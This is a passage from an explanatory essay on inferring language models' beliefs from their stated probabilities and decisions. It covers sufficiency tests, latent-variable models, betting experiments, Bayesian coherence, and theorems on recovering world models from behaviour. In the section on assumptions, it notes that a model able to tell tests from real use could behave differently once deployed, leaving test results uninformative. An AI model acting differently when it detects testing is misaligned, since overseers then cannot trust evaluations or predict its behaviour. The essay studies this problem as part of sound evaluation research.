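The researchers rescaled the stated probabilities to fit the actual rates of disease, which would correct for errors of scale such as a model always guessing too high. All 16 combinations still failed the sufficiency test, as one would expect, since rescaling a number can't add information it lacks.

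Random variation is a better reason to discount a failed sufficiency test. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient is ill is a steady 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another, but it states 30% for both. In a separate run, it will be more inclined to test the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill. Its decisions will therefore carry information about illness that its stated probabilities lack, and it will fail the sufficiency test even though it has definite beliefs and isn't hiding them. To allow for this, researchers have to treat the stated probability as an imperfect measure of the belief, like every other answer.

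### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder do this with a latent-variable model, a statistical model that explains what we observe by something we don't. They suppose that for each case (a patient, say) the language model has an unobserved number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. Each of its answers depends on *z* and on chance. Once *z* is fixed, the answers have nothing further in common. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the formula is

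logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Here β*ⱼ* is always positive, so a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely, and a larger β*ⱼ* makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, and this value of *z* is its decision threshold.

For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.2. The model then answers yes 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3.

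For the stated probability, Smolin and Wilder use a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like or skewed curve for numbers between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

Its average is *z*, and a larger φ means less scatter. Setting the average to *z* fixes the scale of *z*, so if a model always stated half its real degree of belief, the inferred *z* would be too low.

The formulas have to be this restrictive because a single number with enough decimal places could otherwise encode any list of sixteen answers. The claim that one number explains them all is substantive only because the rules are this simple.

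Each case in Smolin and Wilder's three domains is a kidney patient, a player in the party game Werewolf, or a social science experiment. Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely the event is. One asks for a number, one for a rating on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice between five ranges. Another prompt asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against a player if this were the final vote. The other 12 also ask for decisions and come in matched sets of three.

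| Instructed threshold: act if the probability is at least | Bet: points gained if the event happens (1 point lost if not) | Error costs: how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

A bet that gains *r* points or loses one has an expected gain of *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* exceeds 1/(*r* + 1), the same threshold as for the error costs. A model that follows its instructions and cares only about expected points should therefore answer all three prompts in any one row the same way.

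### Predicting answers that the observer hasn't seen

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model and domain, they fitted the formulas on about four fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood.

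They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction ranks two cases correctly when the model's actual answers to them differ. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Scores for less capable models were much lower and broadly followed the order of the models' general ability. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. It should have helped if decisions had also depended on, for example, an eagerness to intervene that varied from patient to patient.

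The model could still be following sixteen unconnected rules that all respond to the same details, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. The answers would then rise and fall together without any shared belief. The fitted formulas can't rule this out, because each prompt has its own α and β, learned from examples of that prompt.

So Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict answers to kinds of prompt that the formulas had never been fitted to. They used a single rule for all twelve matched decisions:

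logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fitted α and β on two of the three framings, such as thresholds and error costs, and predicted answers to the third. They also fitted the rule on two domains and predicted the third, and then changed both framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they lost much more of their accuracy.

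This is better evidence of a shared belief. Someone who has seen a model decide about kidney patients can work out *z* for a Werewolf player from some of the model's decisions, then use the odds of a new bet to predict whether the model will accept it. If the model were following sixteen unconnected rules, there would be no reason to expect such predictions to be right.

But the prompts cover only a narrow range of behaviour. Each one names the event and tells the model to reason before answering, so a capable model can write down a probability and compare it with the threshold. A behaviourist can count that as acting on a degree of belief, but Bennett's argument requires more varied occasions, including ones where the fact matters and nobody has mentioned it, as in the bakery's maintenance budget. The instructed thresholds are also all at or below a third, so they don't test whether a model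 will hold back until it is nearly certain. Smolin and Wilder themselves say a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything.

### How good a single stated probability is

For capable models, asking sixteen questions about every patient seems mostly unnecessary. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the stated probability alone with predictions based on all the other available answers. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance for the best models, but considerably less for weak ones.

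This is compatible with the failures Yamin and colleagues found. Their sufficiency test checks whether a decision contains *any* information about the truth beyond what the stated probability contains. A stated probability can omit some of that information and still predict most of what a model will do. Smolin and Wilder ran a related test with the inferred *z* in place of the stated probability, and for highly capable models the leftover information averaged less than 5% on their relative scale. This test was probably easier to pass because they estimated *z* from all sixteen answers, including the decision under test.

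Capable models' stated probabilities also seem fairly robust to how one asks. Yamin and colleagues told models that they would be scored by the squared error of their estimates. Under this rule, a model minimises its expected penalty by stating its real degree of belief. The instruction changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's estimates about as much as repeating the original question did. Llama's estimates moved by about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for a repeat.

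### The same odds in different words

A model can have a stable belief and still respond differently to equivalent decisions. Suppose it puts the chance of an event at 60% but refuses a bet that pays two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet has an expected gain of 0.8 points, so the refusal looks like evidence that the model doesn't really believe the chance is 60%.

Smolin and Wilder compared the threshold in each prompt with the value of *z* at which the model switched. GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions most closely. Qwen3 32B was further off and Gemma 3 4B further still, and both switched at different values of *z* depending on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction.

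But their choices still tended to rise with *z* in every framing. A model that was reluctant to bet generally became less reluctant as the probability inferred from its other answers rose. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities to which they apply the stated rule. They also point out that reluctance to bet could be ordinary risk aversion. If so, the refused bet reflects a difference in how the model treats bets and doesn't show that its degree of belief is below one third.

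The matched prompts can also help expose the model that halves its stated probabilities. If it follows an instruction to act at 20%, it will start acting on patients for whom it states only 10%. An observer would notice the mismatch but couldn't be sure whether the model was misreporting its beliefs or misapplying the threshold.

### Stated probabilities that don't match actions

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between what models state and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models to estimate probabilities for 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed the models the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should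 bet on yes if the market's probability is 45%. No model bet in line with its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and some, including the GPT models, bet against it more often than not.

The stronger models could do the arithmetic, since GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini 2.5 bet perfectly on a fair coin. Each model also mostly chose the same side of the Metaculus bets when Pal and colleagues gave it a different goal to maximise, so those bets weren't random. The models seem to have been acting on something stable that their stated probabilities didn't capture.

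The betting prompt may have changed the models' beliefs. It showed the market's probability, which the earlier question had left out, and asked the model to form its own estimate before betting. Seeing a market probability of 45% might reasonably lower an estimate of 60%. But a model that moved only part of the way towards the market would stop above 45% and still bet on yes, so this explains changes in the size of bets better than changes in direction. The model might also have reconsidered the question and reached a different view. The example prompt that Pal and colleagues published shows only a bet on yes, which could have biased models towards yes. A cleaner test would show the market's probability in both prompts and balance examples of bets on yes and no.

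Two other findings appear to conflict. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports that models in its 2026 experiments often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether it would commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

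Both can be true. A model may abstain mainly when it is least confident, so that its confidence predicts its abstentions, yet still abstain far too rarely when errors are heavily penalised. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, its choices would rise with *z*, but its threshold would not move enough with the stakes.

Kumaran's result also suggests that a model's stated confidence and actions might agree because both express how ready it is to commit, which might depend only loosely on the evidence. This is a greater worry when someone asks the model how confident it is in its own answer than when they ask how likely a patient is to be ill. But in both cases, agreement alone doesn't show that either the model's words or its actions reflect what it believes about the world.

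### Separating bad beliefs from bad decisions

When a model makes a poor decision, it may have misjudged the probability or failed to act sensibly on a good estimate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two by using invented problems in which they knew the correct probability and specified the costs. They divided the total loss from a decision as follows:

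total loss = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra expected loss from taking the action that is best given the model's stated probability instead of the action that is best given the correct probability. The residual is the difference between the loss from the model's actual action and the loss from the action that is best given its stated probability.

Suppose the correct chance of disease is 40%, a missed case does 2 units of harm, and a needless test does 1. The expected harm is 0.6 with testing and 0.8 without it. A model that states a 20% chance should advise against testing if it acts on that estimate, so its belief loss is 0.2. If it recommends the test, its total loss is zero and its residual is −0.2. A negative residual may mean that the model based its decision on a better estimate than the one it stated.

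OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a medium reasoning setting, made no errors in either its beliefs or its decisions on the simplest problems. Models that were perfect on those problems lost points on harder ones mainly because their beliefs were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also made errors in its decisions. Even when Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, it chose the action that the probability implied only 87 to 90% of the time. When a model can't reason first, a mismatch between its stated beliefs and its actions may therefore be a calculation error.

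Training can also make a model's stated probabilities diverge from its decisions. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, their decisions improved without a corresponding improvement in their stated probabilities. Rewarding only accurate probabilities didn't reliably improve decisions. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on using matching question formats in training and testing. A different training method could therefore weaken the close agreement that Smolin and Wilder found in the best models, so anyone relying on a new model's stated probabilities should check them against its decisions again.

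Such checks also matter for inferring a model's preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a model's implicit utilities from its choices and stated probabilities. It needs the probabilities because the same choice fits different utilities under different beliefs. If the stated probabilities don't match the model's beliefs, the inferred preferences may be wrong too.

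### Breaking the rules of probability

So far the comparison has been between a model's belief about one event and its decisions about that event. Probability theory also constrains how beliefs about *different* events fit together. One such constraint is Bayes' theorem, which gives the right degree of belief after new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease, and thinks that a certain blood result occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 15% of people without it. If the patient has that result, the chance of disease should become

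(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

A model that instead says 35% has contradicted its own earlier answers.

Pal and colleagues ran this kind of test with diabetes records, revealing some of a patient's measurements first and the rest later. The models' updated probabilities differed greatly from what Bayes' theorem implied, typically by 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra measurements made the predictions worse for every model except GPT-4o. However, because models often refused to state a number, the researchers used the probability each model gave to a single letter, T or F, as its next token, and that need not be a degree of belief.

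Their other results show how much the choice of confidence measure can matter. They told models that an answer was wrong and checked whether the models kept the answer more often when they had been more confident. They scored this relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama's score was only 0.04 when they measured confidence by output probabilities, but 0.59 when they measured it by how often repeated runs gave the same answer.

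Newer work still finds incoherence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. When they are, an answer that departs from Bayes' theorem can be more accurate than one that follows it. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, each three times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. Starting from 20%, one symptom raises the chance of disease to 43%, and both raise it to 69% if they are independent. But if the second symptom nearly always accompanies the first, it adds little and the right answer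 stays near 43%. A model that wrongly assumes independence will calculate 69%, when a rough estimate of 45% would be more accurate.

Coherence also depends on the model and on how the questions are asked. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more coherently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, for example by changing when the same event was described differently. Stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but a model can read its earlier answers there and keep to them, so this coherence shows less about any belief it had beforehand. In separate conversations, different lines of reasoning may lead a model to different beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder also found when they compared runs with different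 reasoning.

### Incoherent beliefs that still guide action

Yamin and colleagues tested coherence in the same study as their tests of decisions, using the law of iterated expectation. This law says that the overall chance of disease must equal the average of its chances in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. With high blood pressure as the circumstance, it becomes

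P(ill) = P(high) × P(ill if high) + P(not high) × P(ill if not high)

The models typically broke this law by substantially more than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently best, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well on this one.

Suppose a clinic's model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. In response to separate questions, it gives a 50% chance that his blood pressure is high, a 60% chance of disease if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The last three answers imply a 40% chance of disease, not 30%, so the model is incoherent.

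The nurse now gives the system a series of decisions about the same patient. It recommends screening when the instructed threshold is 20% and declines when the threshold is 33.3%. It accepts a bet that pays four to one and refuses one that pays two to one. These answers all fit a degree of belief of 0.3, and would pass both Yamin and colleagues' tests and Smolin and Wilder's. But those tests compare decisions about a single proposition, so they don't check whether the system's beliefs about different propositions fit together as the laws of probability require. The near-rational agents in Yamin and colleagues' proofs need a number that guides their choices, but their numbers need not form a probability distribution.

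The incoherence could still lose the model money if it would buy or sell tickets that pay one dollar when a statement is true, at the prices its answers imply. Someone could sell it a ticket on "ill with high blood pressure" for 30 cents and one on "ill without high blood pressure" for 10 cents, then buy a ticket on "ill" from it for 30 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses 10 cents.

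Such mistakes don't show that the model has no beliefs, because an interpretationist needs a system to be only roughly rational, and people break the laws of probability too. But the mistakes limit what an observer can infer. If the nurse knows that the model's degree of belief is 0.3, she can predict its decisions about screening this patient, but she can't use the laws of probability to predict what it will believe after she takes his blood pressure. She would have to give it the reading and ask again.

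## How far behaviour in known conditions fixes beliefs about new ones

Before using an AI system on a new group of patients, a hospital may have to predict what the system will do from how it treated a previous group. If that behaviour revealed the system's world model, the hospital could use the model to make the prediction. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems that seem to conflict on whether this is possible. Some show that a capable system's behaviour reveals an accurate causal model of its surroundings. Others show that an observer can know everything about a system's behaviour in one environment and still be unable to tell which of two treatments it will prefer in another.

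### Reading a causal model off choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that faces the same decision in many versions of its environment. Each version comes from an intervention, such as fixing one variable, or from a mixture of two interventions, one applied with probability *q* and the other applied otherwise. The agent knows which version it is in but gets no new training there. If it makes the best decision in every version, its decisions determine the causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including which affect which and with what probabilities.

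Suppose that the navigation assistant is choosing a route when a high river can close the bridge, and that a dam upstream controls the river. The journey times are the same as before, so the assistant should take the bridge if the chance that it is open is above 0.75. An experimenter wants to know how likely the assistant thinks the bridge is to be open when the dam raises the river. She tells the assistant that the dam has raised the river, and it chooses the tunnel. This shows only that its degree of belief that the bridge is open is below 0.75.

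She then describes a mixture. With probability *q* the dam raises the river, and otherwise engineers force the bridge open. When *q* is 0 the bridge is certainly open and the assistant takes it, and when *q* is 1 the assistant takes the tunnel. Suppose it switches at *q* = 0.5. At that point the overall chance of an open bridge must be 0.75, so if *p* is the chance that the bridge is open when the river is high,

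0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

and *p* is 0.5. When she says that the dam has lowered the river, the assistant takes the bridge, so this time she mixes in an intervention that closes it. If the assistant switches at *q* = 5/6, then 5/6 × *p* = 0.75 and *p* is 0.9.

The assistant therefore acts as if raising the river reduces the chance of an open bridge from 0.9 to 0.5. It might instead have thought that high rivers and closed bridges tend to occur together only because storms cause both. In that case, the dam would have made no difference to its choices.

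The experimenter can also infer the assistant's beliefs about variables that don't directly affect the journey. Suppose the same method shows that the assistant gives the bridge a 0.82 chance of being open when nobody touches the dam. If it gives the bridge a 0.5 chance when the river is high and 0.9 otherwise, she can infer from its route choices alone that it gives the river a 0.2 chance of being high, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

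Real agents don't always make the best decision, but Richens and Everitt show that if an agent's expected utility is never far below the best possible, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. The recovered model may still miss weak causal links. The result also has rare exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises only the average outcome can ignore a variable that affects how much outcomes vary but not their average.

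For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, she must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause the symptoms she sees.

### Systems that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. At each step, the agent sees the environment's state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability. The researchers recover these probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals.

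Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.8. The robot will push the door ten times, closing it after each success, and must first commit to opening it either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance of success. When *r* is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance. A robot that picks the likelier goal will therefore switch from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" when *r* goes from 7 to 8, and anyone who sees this can conclude that each push works with a probability of roughly 0.74 to 0.84. More pushes would narrow the range.

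The theorem covers agents that are far from perfect. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door and goals of up to 101 steps, this is about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often.

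Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that pursues only immediate results can do so perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, to open a door on the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but for agents that act at random its proof needs δ to be below 0.5. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals succeeds half the time whatever the door is like. It therefore always does at least half as well as the best possible robot, even though we can learn nothing about the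 door from its choices.

These theorems recover the environment's real probabilities, because the agent's success depends on them. Savage's theorem instead finds whatever beliefs fit a person's preferences, and Richens and colleagues point out that one could fit a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. An observer who suspects that a system is mistaken wants to know the system's own world model, not the true one. Richens and colleagues' proof also recovers that model, true or false, if the agent is nearly optimal according to it, but this requires assuming from the start that the agent has a world model.

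Pursuing many goals in one environment also requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to that environment. If the river and the bridge change in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing how likely each combination of river and bridge states is to follow the previous one. It doesn't need to know whether the river closes the bridge until somebody starts using the dam to control the river.

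### Two world models that fit the same evidence

The hospital has seen its system in only one environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer in this position can work out. They assume that the system picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. They also assume *grounding*, which means that for every decision available in the known environment, the system's beliefs about its outcomes match the real probabilities.

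In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody records. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows the outcomes that two world models imply, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Each pair gives the outcome for treatment 0, then for treatment 1.

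| Hidden type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes (both models) | Pressure set to 1, first model | Pressure set to 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the hospital's observations. But if blood pressure were set to 1, an AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, which it expects to work for 80% of patients, compared with 20% for treatment 0. An AI with the second model would choose treatment 0, which it expects to work for 80%, compared with 40% for treatment 1.

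Patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 are all of types 1 and 4, and the evidence doesn't show how the other types would respond if a drug gave them the same blood pressure. Even so, an observer might easily have felt sure that the AI would choose treatment 1, because among patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, that treatment works for everyone and treatment 0 works for only half.

### How much the evidence rules out

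The observer can still put limits on what the AI believes. Bellot and colleagues define a *preference gap*. Here, it is the AI's expected success rate under treatment 1 minus its expected success rate under treatment 0, once the drug has set everyone's blood pressure to 1.

For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, the drug changes nothing. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap. The evidence doesn't constrain what the AI believes about the other 60%. At one extreme, it may think that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none, which contributes −0.6. At the other extreme, it may think the reverse, which contributes 0.6. The gap must therefore lie between

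0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The gap is 0.6 in the first model in the table and exactly −0.4 in the second. The reverse gap, treatment 0 minus treatment 1, could be as low as −0.8. Without any evidence, both lower limits would have been −1.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the evidence makes some other decision better. It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all decisions but one. With two treatments the definitions are equivalent, and the medical AI meets neither, because its preference gap could be positive or negative. Whenever the limits include both signs, two world models fit the evidence and favour different decisions, so the uncertainty doesn't come from a weakness in the method.

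The most important factor is how common the new condition already was. Suppose that 80% of the old patients had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates among them. They would contribute 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to the gap, and the rest could subtract at most 0.2, leaving a gap of at least 0.2. The observer could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, she can be certain if more than two thirds of the old patients had a blood pressure of 1.

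### What more evidence adds

Seeing the AI in more environments tightens the limits. Suppose the new patients will have both their blood pressure and their diet fixed. The observer has already seen the AI treat patients on a ward that fixes only their diet. Anyone on that ward whose blood pressure happens to be 1 is already in the new condition, so the ward may provide many more relevant cases than the rest of the hospital. For each treatment, the observer can use whichever environment gives the tighter limit.

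By contrast, Bellot and colleagues prove that if someone tells the AI only that blood pressure works differently at the new hospital, its earlier behaviour doesn't narrow the preference gap at all. The gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, because the AI may imagine any change. Data about the new patients restores some predictability. In their example, the AI moves to an older population and knows that 90% of these patients have a blood pressure of 1, but not why. For patients with that blood pressure, the advantage of treatment 1 is then at least −0.55, though the corresponding lower limit for treatment 0 is still −1.

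An observer can learn much more if she knows which variables affect which. The example is difficult because patients' hidden types affect both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. If nothing hidden affected both, the patients with a natural blood pressure of 1 would be representative of all patients. An AI that knew this would expect treatment 1 to work for all the new patients and treatment 0 to work for half, a gap of 0.5.

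Limits also remain when the assumptions are relaxed somewhat. Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs about the known environment be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. They sampled possible beliefs at random and estimated that the two lower limits would fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They also considered an AI that reliably prefers a decision only if it is better by some minimum amount. If that amount were 0.25, the observer in the 80% case could no longer be certain, because the gap there might be only 0.2.

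Uncertainty about the AI's goal matters more. Suppose the hospital judges success by a blood test, while the AI has acquired its own idea of health from training. The hospital knows only that when the test shows a patient is healthy, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1 produces a good test result in the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1, so the AI must count at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of all patients as successes. As far as the observer knows, it might count every patient who gets treatment 0 as a success. The lower limit is therefore

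0.36 − 1 = −0.64

instead of −0.4. For treatment 0 it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Even perfect agreement about healthy results would only raise the first limit to −0.6, because the hospital still wouldn't know how the AI regards patients whose tests show they are ill. If the hospital knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the test, both limits fall to −1.

### Beliefs that no choice reveals

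An observer can't infer some beliefs from an AI's behaviour, however much of it they see. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes its decisions are *counterfactually fair*, meaning that a patient would have done just as well if she had belonged to a different group. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of women. The AI may believe that if these same patients had been men, it would have worked for any share of them, from none to all. The believed difference in success rate could therefore be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. This range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the AI thinks its treatment is unfair, or that it thinks the treatment is even nearly fair.

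She can learn a little more about harm. Bellot and colleagues define treatment 1 as harming a patient if he would have done better with treatment 0. In the original environment, treatment 1 fails for 40% of patients, so the AI can't believe that the treatment harms more than 40%, but it may believe that the treatment harms nobody.

Watching the AI under every possible intervention wouldn't solve this problem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even exact knowledge of each action's effects doesn't always determine what would have happened to the same individual under two different actions. Suppose that each of two treatments works for half of all patients. They might work for the same half or for opposite halves. An AI that only wants patients to recover would behave identically either way, although the first treatment, compared with the second, harms nobody if the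 halves are the same and half of all patients if they are opposite.

### Why the theorems don't conflict

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an observer who sees what an agent does under *every* intervention, including the one that sets blood pressure to 1. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the agent's behaviour under the other interventions determines what it does under that one. If the hospital could see what the medical AI does when blood pressure is set to 1, it would know which of the two models in the table to reject.

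With mixtures, it could also measure the preference gap. Suppose the AI chooses treatment 0 for patients whose blood pressure is fixed at 1. An experimenter mixes this situation with one in which treatment 1 is certain to work and treatment 0 is certain to fail, where the gap is 1. An AI with the second model will switch when

*q* × (−0.4) + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 0

which is at a *q* of about 0.71. Seeing the switch there, she could work back to the gap of −0.4.

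The drawback is that she has to see the behaviour she hoped to predict. With a doctor or an industrial robot, she might have to wait until the new conditions arise. With a language model, she can describe them in a prompt, which takes little effort and harms no patients. However, this works only if the model believes the description and would make the same choice about real patients.

### How well the assumptions fit present systems

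All of these methods require knowing the agent's utility, and small errors in it can greatly distort the inferred beliefs. Suppose the navigation assistant dislikes tunnels enough to take the bridge whenever the chance that it is open is above 0.65, while the experimenter still assumes a threshold of 0.75. Its real degrees of belief are still 0.5 for a high river and 0.9 for a low one. From its switching points, she would calculate 0.64 for the high river and 1.04 for the low one. The second figure is impossible, so she would notice the mistake, but the first looks reasonable. This is a practical worry because Smolin and Wilder found, when they compared bets with direct instructions, that language models sometimes respond differently to decisions with the same stakes.

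The requirement that the agent be nearly optimal can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Nayebi later proved that good *average* performance is enough, even for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

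His results also show that what an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs depends heavily on the choices she offers it. If the agent only bets at even odds on whether an event will happen, its choices show whether it thinks the event is more or less likely than not, and even a perfect agent's choices may reveal nothing more. To find out how likely the agent thinks the event is, the observer must let it choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. Suppose she uses ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that thinks the bridge has a 74% chance of being open will prefer betting on the bridge to any lottery with a chance of 65% or less, but will prefer the 75% lottery to the bet, so she estimates 70%.

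For a perfect agent, Nayebi's theorem guarantees a typical error of at most 0.05 with ten lotteries. If the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible by an average of 1%, the guarantee weakens to 0.15. This is because a wrong choice between two nearly equal chances barely lowers the agent's chance of winning but can greatly mislead the observer. So even when an agent performs very well, its choices may reveal its beliefs only roughly.

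The assumption that the observer and the agent use the same variables is harder to defend. Richens and Everitt's experimenter knows which variables matter, and Bellot and colleagues give the AI's world model the same variables as the real environment. A language model may use a variable that the observer has left out, such as whether somebody is testing it. If she has seen the model only in tests, moving it to real use changes a variable that never varied in her evidence. In Bellot and colleagues' calculation, the limits widen towards −1 and 1 as the new condition becomes rarer in the evidence. If the model could always tell tests from real use, even thousands of test results would rule out nothing about it in real use, unless she could assume that the difference doesn't affect its behaviour.

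The recovery theorems assume the agent knows which environment or goal it faces, but systems in real use often have to work out for themselves what has changed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that receive no such information. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same place for the same goal, an agent that does well in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. To recover the environment's probabilities from that memory, they also need to assume that the memory contains enough information to judge the value of other goals.

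In a simple game called ForkWorld, an agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In half of the games the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nobody tells the agent. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, while those that had to rely on memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When the agents with memory first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier that read their internal states did no better than chance at identifying which controls were in force. After they had tried one branch and come back, it was right at least 97% of the time. So even with the same agent, fork and goal, an observer would need to know what had already happened in that game to say what the agent believed about the controls.

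## Which entity holds the belief: the model, a persona or a single conversation

In ForkWorld, the same agent could act as if its controls were normal in one game and swapped in the next without contradicting itself, because it had seen different things in the two games. A language model's weights may be in use in thousands of conversations at once, so an observer has to decide whether answers from different conversations come from a single believer before combining them.

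Suppose the clinic's model discusses the same patient in two conversations, each time with an instruction to recommend a test if the chance of kidney disease is at least 20%. It estimates the chance at 10% in the first conversation and advises against the test, but estimates it at 50% in the second and recommends the test. The estimates are contradictory if one believer holds both, but if there are two believers, they disagree as two doctors might, and each acts sensibly on its own estimate. An observer who averaged the estimates would get 30%, predict that the model would recommend the test in both conversations, and be wrong about the first.

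An observer could also divide a system's answers among too many believers. If every answer had its own believer, no system could contradict itself, and no answer would help to predict another.

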